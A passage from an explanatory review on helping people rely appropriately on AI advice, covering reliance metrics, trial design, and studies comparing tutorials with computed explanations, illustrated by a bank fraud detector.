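For fraud analysts, these findings suggest a session of about an hour. The analysts first see a few correct flags and then the customer who bought petrol across the bridge. They enter the New York and Los Angeles charges and discover that the detector can also miss a theft. They then work through ordinary cases, most of which the detector gets right, and decide whether to block each card. After every case, the trainer tells them whether they were right, including when they reject a correct flag.

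The session should include at least one failure of each kind, because learning about one kind doesn't seem to protect people against another. Otherwise, a few failures are probably enough, since two missed faults made a large difference in one Berlin experiment and a single wrong diagnosis seemed to help in another. Extra failures take time and can make the system seem worse than it is. The trainer needs to make sure learners notice each failure, as Bahner and colleagues did with their feedback, because learners will take an unnoticed failure for a success.

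Refreshers are most useful for failures that users haven't met recently. An analyst who works near the Canadian border will see the petrol problem every week and doesn't need a reminder, but one in Kansas could easily forget it. By their second drive, the simulator drivers were already less alert to problems they hadn't met, so a first refresher within a few weeks seems reasonable, though the timing of later ones is a guess.

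A practice case is likely to work better than an on-screen reminder, though a reminder is easier to add. The Berlin students had all received a warning, and most of those who received nothing else still overlooked the first missed fault. The bank could occasionally put an old, settled case into the analyst's queue, as long as the analysts know about the practice and no customer's card depends on the answer. These cases should include correct flags as well as wrong ones, or the analysts will learn that every unusual-looking case is a test and that they should always reject the flag.

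## Measuring appropriate reliance

A bank that has put its analysts through such a session could judge the result in four ways. It could ask them how much they trust the detector, test whether they can predict what it will do, count how often they follow its right and wrong advice, or check how many of their final decisions are correct. A tutorial can improve results on one of these measures while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

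### Trust, prediction, reliance and joint accuracy

Trust is the easiest to measure. Klein and Mueller's group published an eight-item trust questionnaire in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). One item includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time," and a good tutorial should make people less willing to agree with that. The paper also notes that people usually trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others. An average over eight items can't show whether they trust it for the right tasks.

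Watching what people do is a better way to measure reliance than asking them about it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of only 0.43 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Trust can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people who saw computed explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who didn't, but the two groups' trust ratings were almost identical (4.4 and 4.45 out of 7).

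Prediction tests are the most direct measure of what a tutorial teaches, and Linja's digit studies used only these tests. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it, which helps separate knowledge from lucky guesses.

Marking predictions right or wrong works for digits, but it can be too crude for a system with many possible outputs. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had 69 people predict the moves of a program playing an expanded version of noughts and crosses. They scored each prediction by subtracting the value the program assigned to the predicted move from the value it assigned to its own move, so someone who picked a different move that the program valued equally lost nothing. With this scoring, two versions of the program's explanations gave noticeably different results on 6 of the 17 predictions,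 compared with only one under right-or-wrong marking.

Reliance is how people use the advice, and joint accuracy is the share of decisions that the person and the system together get right. The bank presumably cares most about joint accuracy, but this is a poor measure of what the analysts have learned, because it also depends on how good they and the detector already were. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that aimed to measure appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance.

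### Two tutorials that halve overreliance

The usual formulas are:

overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

underreliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose an analyst sees the detector's yes-or-no answer for each of 100 cards and then decides whether the card has been stolen. The detector is right about 80 of them. The table compares the analyst's decisions before training with those after each of two imaginary tutorials.

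| | Before training | After tutorial A | After tutorial B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 76 | 74 | 57 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 7.5% | 29% |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 86 | 69 |

With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one. The score after tutorial A is therefore 74 + 12 = 86. More generally, if *p* is the share of advice that is right,

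joint accuracy = *p*(1 − underreliance) + (1 − *p*)(1 − overreliance).

Both tutorials halve overreliance, so they would look equally good in a study that measured only overreliance. But the analyst rejects two more pieces of correct advice than before after tutorial A, and 19 more after tutorial B. After tutorial B, the analyst scores below the 80 that someone would get by accepting every answer without looking.

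These scores count all mistakes equally, but some mistakes are often worse than others. Compared with no training, tutorial B prevents 8 cases of following wrong advice and causes 19 of rejecting right advice. It would be better than no training if following wrong advice did more than 19/8, or about 2.4, times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Even then, tutorial A would be better than B, because it prevents the same 8 mistakes and causes only 2.

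### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Tutorial B seems to have made the analyst suspicious of the detector in general, while tutorial A taught the analyst something about when the detector is wrong. This difference can be quantified with signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing how well people tell two kinds of event apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used the theory to describe how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on their work to study how people take advice.

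The calculation needs two proportions. *H* is the share of right advice that the person follows, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that the person follows (the same as overreliance). Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.95) is 1.64. Sensitivity is zero when a person follows wrong advice as readily as right advice, and it rises as the person gets better at telling them apart. Bias is negative when the person tends to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it.

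Before training, the analyst's sensitivity is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 and the bias is −1.24. Tutorial A raises sensitivity to 1.69 and moves the bias to −0.59. Tutorial B moves the bias to −0.15 but leaves sensitivity almost unchanged at 0.81. After tutorial B, the analyst accepts less of both correct and incorrect advice but is no better at telling them apart.

A bias near zero may look like a sensible target, but tutorial B came closest to it and did the most damage. Berger and colleagues show that when an AI is more accurate than the person, leaning towards its advice improves joint accuracy. The best bias also depends on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a standard for accepting statements that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. (Anyone comparing studies should check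 the signs. That paper counts a caught error as a hit, so a tendency to accept comes out positive.)

A higher total score can also be mistaken for a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by about two to four percentage points, but people rejected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people discriminate between the two.

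Small samples cause problems for all these measures. If the analyst rejected all 20 wrong answers, *F* would be zero and the formula would give an infinite sensitivity. A common correction adds one half to the number followed and one to the total, which makes *F* 0.5/21, or about 2%. Estimates of *F* are also imprecise, since an analyst who follows 8 of 20 wrong answers could have a true rate from roughly 20% to 60%. The measures are therefore more useful as averages over many people than for judging one analyst.

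### What the user would have decided alone

An analyst who never looks at the detector's advice but judges 80% of cards correctly would agree with 64 of the detector's 80 right answers and 4 of its 20 wrong ones, if the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Overreliance and underreliance would both be 20%, and sensitivity would be 1.68, almost the same as after tutorial A. These measures therefore can't distinguish someone who uses the advice well from someone who ignores it and knows a lot about stolen cards.

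The remedy is to ask for an answer before showing the advice, then let the person change it. Schemmer and colleagues use the two answers to calculate:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches from a wrong first answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right first answer despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

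Both leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from those whether the advice made any difference.

To apply this to the two tutorials, suppose the analyst's first answers are right for 55 of the 80 cards the detector gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. Then 69 first answers are correct and 39 disagree with the detector. Suppose also that neither tutorial affects these first answers, and that the analyst never changes an answer the detector agrees with.

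| | Before training | After tutorial A | After tutorial B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 21/25 = 84% | 19/25 = 76% | 2/25 = 8% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4/14 = 29% | 12/14 = 86% | 12/14 = 86% |

After tutorial B, the advice corrects two of the analyst's mistakes and introduces two new ones. The final score is 69, the same as the analyst would have got alone, so the detector does not improve the score. Berger and colleagues calculate sensitivity from disagreements only. In this example, that sensitivity is 0.43 before training, 1.77 after tutorial A and slightly less than zero after tutorial B. The 0.81 calculated earlier for tutorial B came entirely from the analyst's own knowledge of fraud.

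Other measures based on the first answer are less informative. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people switch to the AI's answer. Across the 39 disagreements, it falls from 79% to 54% after tutorial A and to 10% after tutorial B, but it doesn't show whether the analyst was right to switch. For numerical answers, researchers measure how far people move towards the advice. Someone who estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

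*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports a more useful single figure, the share of disagreements that end in a correct decision. The share was 64% before training, 79% after tutorial A and 36% after tutorial B. This measure ranks the three results correctly but doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. Tutorial A meets this standard, because the analyst and the detector together score 86, while the analyst alone scores 69 and the detector alone scores 80. An untrained analyst falls short, because the two together only match the detector alone. A tutorial can't be expected to eliminate every mistake, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn. If all its errors were like that, the best policy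 would be to always follow whichever is more accurate, the person or the AI.

Asking participants for a first answer takes time, and they may defend an answer once they have committed to it. When a study hasn't collected first answers, Berger and colleagues estimate the disagreements from a separate group that worked without the AI. An experimenter could also ask only half of the participants for a first answer and check whether the other half made similar final decisions.

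### A fair trial

Comparing tutorials with computed explanations requires four randomly assigned groups. Everyone sees the system's advice. One group gets no further help, one also sees a computed explanation for each case, one takes the tutorial, and one gets both.

Using separate groups prevents practice in one condition from affecting the results of the next. In one study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same skin lesions three times, first unaided, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with explanations added. Any improvement in the last round could have come from having already seen each lesion twice. The computed explanations should be good ones, and at least some should be global, so that the tutorial doesn't do better merely because its scope is wider.

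All four groups should also spend the same amount of time preparing, to rule out the effect of extra time. While the others take the tutorial, the groups without one could work through ordinary cases and see the system's answer and the correct answer for each. Researchers should record how long people spend on each test case, because explanations take time to read and a slower group may simply be thinking harder.

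The test cases have to be new, so that people can't do well by remembering the answers. Some should look like a failure people were taught about but be cases the system gets right. For example, a real theft near the bridge would help identify people who had only learned to distrust every flag from a border town.

Errors should be about as common in the test as in ordinary use. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected cases so that it was right only half the time. This let them study right and wrong advice efficiently, but it favors training that makes people more suspicious of the AI. If the detector in the first table were right about only 50 cards in 100, and the analyst's rates of overreliance and underreliance stayed the same, the scores would be about 58 before training, 76 after tutorial A and 66 after tutorial B. Tutorial B would look like an eight-point improvement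 instead of an 11-point loss. It would appear to help whenever the detector was right less than about 63% of the time.

Researchers could include extra errors in the test and then recalculate the score for a realistic error rate. But people who see errors often will probably become warier than they would be at work, and recalculating the score can't correct for that. Using a longer test or more participants is safer.

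Researchers should include some errors that the tutorial doesn't cover and score them separately. A tutorial on border towns could make analysts better at spotting that problem but also more confident about everything else. The experiment on deferring to an AI gives some reason to worry about this, because people who had been taught made worse decisions on topics they hadn't practised than on those they had. A single average over both kinds of error would hide the difference, particularly if most of the errors in the test were kinds the tutorial covered.

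Finally, everyone should take another test some weeks later, after using the system normally. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly measured reliance in one-off interactions and have rarely followed how it changes. An immediate test can't show whether a tutorial's effect will last more than a few days, and Beggiato's drivers tended to forget the limits they hadn't encountered. An immediate test also favours the tutorial, because a month later the analyst will have to remember the lesson, while the computed explanation will still be on the screen.

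### How large the trial has to be

Klein and Mueller's own group is sceptical of experiments like this. *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to avoid complicated experiments with many conditions and to run small studies of particular hypotheses, with experienced practitioners doing realistic work. It argues that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the system's design. *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems* (Klein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that some constraints of laboratory research aren't appropriate for evaluating such systems.

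Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so their findings may not hold for practitioners. Seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Studies also need to be quick. Hoffman and colleagues describe a senior official's complaint that data from military experiments were often obsolete by the time they arrived. A tutorial on a system that changes every few months could easily become obsolete too.

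Whether ten people per group are enough depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that people's overreliance rates typically differ from their group's average by about 20 percentage points. Ten per group would then be plenty to detect a drop from 80% to 40%. But researchers would need about 63 per group, or roughly 250 people across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between a tutorial and a computed explanation at the usual 5% significance level. That is an ordinary size for this field, since the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged about 309 participants.

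A bank that only wants to know whether its tutorial helps can therefore start with a dozen analysts and old, settled cases. It should still keep the advice's error rate at its normal level and count both the correct advice that analysts reject and the wrong advice they accept, or it could end up adopting tutorial B.

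## What computed explanations do to reliance

A tutorial must help people more than the computed explanations they could see with every case instead to justify the time it takes. On many tasks a small benefit would be enough, because explanations often make people more likely to follow advice whether it is right or wrong, and their average effect on accuracy is close to zero. But explanations can greatly reduce overreliance when they let people check the answer quickly.

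### Reviews and law school questions

By 2020, studies had found that people made better decisions when they saw an AI's advice with explanations than when they worked alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in these studies the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone scored 87%. The explanations could have raised people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

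Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of either beers or books were positive or negative, with advice from a language model that was correct on 42 of them. Others answered 20 reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with advice from an AI that was correct on 13. Around 100 people took part in each condition of each task.

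One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as "positive, 63%". Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that most influenced the answer. No program of the time could write a sensible explanation for the LSAT questions, so the researchers condensed explanations from a preparation book and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers.

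On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in those averages.

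The exception was the book reviews, where highlighted words raised participants' accuracy on the reviews the AI got wrong by about 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. People found most of those reviews easy, and participants learned the right answer after every question, so they had a good chance to notice the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this made them warier, and more participants reported mostly ignoring the AI on this task than on the other two.

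The confidence figure was also a hard baseline to beat. In each set of 50 reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes fell among the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so it was wrong on 28% of those and 4% of the rest. Someone who read those 25 carefully and accepted the AI's answer on the others could have caught all but one of its mistakes. A few participants did something like this, and one reported accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. The figures were this useful only because the researchers had first corrected the model's raw confidence scores, which were unreliable.

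The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, which isn't very surprising because 18 of the 25 doubtful answers in each set of reviews were right.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

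Explanations made no significant difference to this. The second figure was −0.25 (95% interval −0.43 to −0.06) where people saw explanations and −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) where they didn't. However, the results with and without explanations mostly came from different experiments, with different tasks, systems and participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

In a more recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments in which separate groups did the same task with either the AI's advice alone or the advice plus an explanation. Across 7,706 people, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 on the same scale (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores typically vary by about ten percentage points, that is a gain of just under one point.

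Even that estimate may be too high. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, which was not significant, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Haag also compared types of explanation. The average effect was 0.11 for lists or highlights of important features, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals (what would have changed the answer), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

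Accuracy can stay almost the same while reliance gets worse. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time, as it was on the reviews, and explanations make people follow its right advice two percentage points more often and its wrong advice ten points more often. With two possible answers, the first change adds 0.84 × 2 = 1.7 points to their accuracy and the second takes away 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points. Overreliance rises by ten points, but accuracy barely changes. Both meta-analyses measured task performance, so their results don't distinguish this case from one in which explanations have no effect.

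The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn to use explanations. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether people's answers were right. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was 0.30, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference when people got no explanations.

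Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn what an explanation reveals about the AI's reliability. This would matter a good deal for tutorials, since most consist largely of practice with feedback. But the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments varied whether people received feedback. Participants in the review and LSAT experiments received feedback after every question, and those who saw explanations with a confidence figure did no better than those who saw only the figure.

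### A maze with its path drawn

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, started from the idea that people who accept an AI's answer without checking it are often saving effort. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. To test this, they had people work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the path it had supposedly taken, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

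Here is a small version with two exits, A and B. The AI has suggested B. The hash signs are walls, the stars show the AI's path, and the X marks where the path goes through a wall.

```
#########
S*.#....A
#*##.####
#****X**B
#########
```

A person who isn't shown the AI's path has to search the maze to find out whether B is right, while someone who sees it can follow the stars from S and reach a wall at the seventh step. They then have to find the answer themselves only in mazes where the AI's path fails, as it does here (the answer is A, reached by turning upwards just before the wall).

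Some invented timings show when this is worth doing. Suppose that solving a large maze takes 60 seconds and following a drawn path takes 10. Someone who checks every path, and solves only the 20% of mazes where it fails, spends 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds per maze instead of 60. In general, if *s* is the time needed to solve the maze, *c* the time needed to check the path and *p* the share of answers that are right, checking is quicker than solving when

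*c* < *p* × *s*.

For the large maze, checking saves time if it takes less than 48 seconds. For a small maze that takes 8 seconds to solve and 6 to check, the average time with the path is 7.6 seconds, so the path saves only 0.4 seconds.

Accepting every answer is quicker still, but it is wrong one time in five. Compared with that, checking the large mazes takes 22/0.2 = 110 seconds for each mistake avoided, and solving them all takes 300. Many people would presumably spend 110 seconds to avoid a mistake but not 300.

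The experiments fit this reasoning fairly well. In the first, with 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had expected a reduction on the middle size too. Another experiment gave the path in words, such as "left, up, right", which takes much longer to follow. Overreliance was higher than with the drawn path and no different from when people had no explanation. Overreliance also fell when people could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

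People's accuracy on the largest mazes also rose when they saw the path, which suggests that they weren't simply rejecting more advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research on a different remedy, "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can use the AI's help, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. People then followed less wrong advice, but also less right advice.

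The mazes were close to the most favourable test possible for explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw and every right answer with a sound path. An algorithm that explains a real classifier can't guarantee either.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize the maze result in *In Search of Verifiability*, claiming that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They don't think it matters much, for a single decision, whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A person can check a drawn path even if the AI found the exit another way.

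The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. Suppose an AI answers a question about where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that names Ulm. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The AI may have relied on that praise, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can only find that out by reading the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

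Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, including the reviews and the LSAT questions, where people did just as well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were out, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

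Suppose, for instance, that a maze has three working exits and the task is to say which is nearest. They predict that drawing only the path to the AI's choice wouldn't help, because a person can't tell from one path whether another exit is closer, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. That seems mostly right, although the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest available.

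Checking an explanation can often show that a system's answer is right, but not that it is wrong. In a maze, a valid path proves that the exit is reachable, but if the path shown goes through a wall, there might still be another route. The same is true of real systems. If a fraud detector highlights two charges, one from each side of the international bridge at Sault Ste. Marie, the analyst can see that one person could have made both. The detector's reason for flagging the card is then unconvincing, but the card might still be stolen.

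Many decisions can't be verified when they are made. Two people might submit identical loan applications, and one might repay while the other defaults. No explanation of the AI's advice could show a loan officer who would repay. Fok and Weld conclude that it makes little sense to call reliance inappropriate just because the advice turned out wrong. They would rather ask whether the person followed their own judgment or the AI's advice according to which was more likely to be right. A tutorial can't offer verification for such tasks either. At most, it can teach people which kinds of applicant the AI tends to misjudge.

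### A diagnosis that changes

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), the simulated diagnosis study mentioned earlier, compared something close to a cognitive tutorial with explanations of individual decisions, but it didn't measure reliance. Eighty students played patients with stomach pain, fatigue and other symptoms. A simulated AI called MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. When the symptoms persisted over several simulated weeks, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease.

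A control group received no explanation. A second group received a global explanation at the start, in a short tutorial on how MediBot tries the most likely diagnosis first and can therefore be wrong. The tutorial included one case where this approach succeeded and one where it initially failed. A third group received local explanations each week, in a chart showing how likely each disease was and a few sentences on MediBot's reasons.

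The students rated MediBot every week on satisfaction, trust, accuracy and several other qualities. The local explanations improved these ratings mainly around the time the diagnosis changed. The tutorial did not affect the ratings at any stage, even though it had warned students about this kind of mistake. In Beggiato's study, by contrast, trust kept rising among drivers who had read about the system's limits in advance. But those drivers spent hours with a system that mostly worked, while the students spent about 20 minutes on a case that went wrong.

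At the end, both explanation groups agreed more strongly than the control group, by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale, that MediBot was following a systematic method and that they understood why it had changed its answer. Alam and Mueller write that the global explanation produced better understanding than the local ones, but their pairwise tests don't support this. The two groups differed by 0.1 points on each statement, which is far from significant. It is safer to conclude that a few minutes of tutorial at the start improved people's sense of understanding about as much as weekly explanations did.

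The experiment suggests that the timing of an explanation affects how people feel about a system, and that people answering questionnaires during a crisis will favour whatever is on the screen at that moment.

A second experiment in the same paper compared forms of local explanation. Written reasons combined with pictures and examples improved satisfaction and trust more than written reasons alone, again mostly while the diagnosis was changing.

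### Explanations that language models write

Language models have made explanations much easier to produce, because a model can follow any answer with a paragraph of reasons. The model generates this paragraph the same way it generates the answer, and unlike a heat map or a list of features, the paragraph isn't tied to the computation that produced the answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had people think aloud while using a large language model to find out which features of its responses influenced them, then tested those features experimentally. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including its wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this overreliance. Clickable sources worked better than either, increasing reliance on correct answers and reducing it on incorrect ones.

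All three results fit the maze findings. A fluent paragraph gives the reader reasons to agree but nothing to check them against. An inconsistency is like a path through a wall. If an answer names one river as the longer of two but includes lengths that show the opposite, the reader can see that something is wrong without knowing any geography. A source lets the reader check the claim itself, so it can also confirm a right answer, which an absence of contradictions can't do.

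Inconsistencies are an unreliable sign of error, however. A wrong answer can come with consistent reasons, and a contradiction helps only if people notice it. As models get better at writing coherent explanations, their remaining mistakes will probably contain fewer inconsistencies. Sources should be a more reliable check, provided that people open them and the pages support the answer.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

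The same type of explanation can reduce overreliance, increase it or have no effect on it. The effort needed to check the answer seems to predict the effect better than the choice of algorithm does.

| Effect on overreliance | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces it | The explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, and mistakes are visible in it | Drawn paths on large mazes; clickable sources |
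| Little or no effect | People can easily do the task unaided, or checking the explanation takes about as much effort as the task | Drawn paths on small mazes; directions in words |
| Increases it | The explanation sounds equally plausible for wrong answers and gives people nothing quick to check | Highlighted words in beer reviews; arguments for LSAT answers; a language model's reasons |

The boundary between the last two rows is uncertain. Directions in words were also hard to check, but they didn't increase overreliance, perhaps because a list of turns isn't very persuasive. In the 2026 study *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected wrong advice about equally often with and without explanations. The book reviews are also hard to place, since the highlighted words seem to have helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Stakes and experience probably matter too, given the effects of the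 bonus in the maze study and the tentative evidence on feedback.

Most of this evidence comes from students or people recruited online, who had little to lose by being wrong. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026), a review of recent studies, argues that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions. It also finds that people need to engage with a decision to rely on advice well, and that this engagement takes effort. A fraud analyst has more reason to check an explanation than a study participant solving a maze, but also has hundreds of other flagged cases to review.

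For that analyst, the best computed explanation would probably show the two charges on a map with the driving time between them. The analyst could then check a border-town flag in seconds, which a tutorial on border towns could not easily improve on. The map wouldn't help with thefts within one country, because the detector doesn't flag them, so a tutorial could plausibly do better on those missed thefts. It could also plausibly do better on tasks like the beer reviews, where the explanations are persuasive but hard to check, though there it would also have to beat a well-calibrated confidence figure, which requires no training time from the user.

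## Whether training beats computed explanations

Trials of onboarding give a modest reason to add training to computed explanations, but little reason to replace the explanations with training. Some trials taught patterns in the task, others covered the cases an AI handles well or badly, and one explained how a system works. The trial that comes closest to a direct comparison of training with explanations taught people very little about the AI's failures.

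### Lessons on spotting fake reviews

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) describe that trial in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* They used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple model, which gives each word a weight, correctly classified 86.3% of unseen reviews. In this model, the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake, because people inventing a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

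The researchers ran three experiments, each with 480 people recruited online. Every participant judged 20 reviews, and guessing would have given 50%.

In the first experiment, people took one of five tutorials or none, then judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake without help. One tutorial listed guidelines from research papers, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and more often mention things outside the hotel, like a husband or a business trip. Three others each consisted of ten practice reviews. People judged each review, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the ten words that most influenced the model's answer, colored red if they suggested a fake review and green if they suggested a genuine one. One of the three used random reviews. The other two used algorithms to choose the reviews, one to cover the important words and the other to repeat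 them at intervals. The fifth tutorial combined guidelines with practice reviews.

People scored about 60% after the tutorials. All five trained groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and the random reviews. The selection algorithms therefore had no visible benefit.

In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and the researchers varied the help people got while judging. Those with no help again scored about 60%, and those who saw red and green highlights scored about 70%. Adding the model's answer, the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy made no significant difference.

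In the third experiment, everyone saw highlights, and half of the participants took a tutorial first. The highlights came from either the simple model or BERT, a neural network. Training improved scores significantly. The published statistics imply a gain of about 0.44 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 12 percentage points, slightly more than chance alone would produce over 20 reviews, the gain was about five points. The simple model's highlights helped people more than BERT's did, even though BERT was more accurate (90.9%).

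The table shows the three experiments together. The figure for highlights alone is estimated by subtracting those five points from the score with both.

| Tutorial beforehand | Highlights while judging | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Below 60% |
| Yes | No | About 60% |
| No | Yes | Perhaps 65% |
| Yes | Yes | About 70% |

On this task, having both a tutorial and highlights seems better than having either alone. Adding highlights to a tutorial improved performance by about ten points, compared with about five for adding a tutorial to highlights, so the computed explanation probably helped more. But the tutorial-only and highlights-only groups were in different experiments, so people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other.

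The highlights also revealed much of the model's answer. Someone who chose the more common colour without considering what the words meant would often have agreed with the model, which was right 86% of the time. This would explain why also showing the model's answer added so little. The ten points may therefore measure the value of the advice more than the value of explaining it.

The tutorials weren't much like cognitive tutorials either. The model happened to classify all ten practice reviews correctly, so nobody saw it fail during practice. Lai and colleagues suggest a failure that a tutorial might have covered. A guest who mentions Chicago in a review of a New York hotel may well be comparing the hotel with a real stay in Chicago, but the model would wrongly treat the word as suspicious. They also write that tutorials should cover a model's caveats as well as its strengths.

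Before the experiments, the researchers tried the tutorials on 16 engineering students. All 12 who saw practice reviews were confused about why the highlighted words mattered. One student memorised them: "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". A sentence explaining why people who invent a stay mention the city would have been easy to add. In the main experiments, learners' opinions of a tutorial were also a poor guide to whether it helped. In the first experiment, 90% of people who took the combined tutorial called it useful, a far higher share than among those who saw random reviews, but it didn't produce better scores.

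In an earlier study, Lai and Tan found that people scored about as well with an AI's help after only a few introductory examples. Comparing separate studies is unreliable, but this is another reason to think the tutorials' effect was small.

### Choosing the cases to teach

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught something closer to a cognitive tutorial. For the experiment on deferring to an AI described earlier, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, they wrote an algorithm that picks cases to show people when an AI is likely to do better than they are. It needs a collection of questions with known answers and works as follows:

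1. For every question, compare how often the person and the AI would be wrong, and record whether the person should answer alone or let the AI answer.
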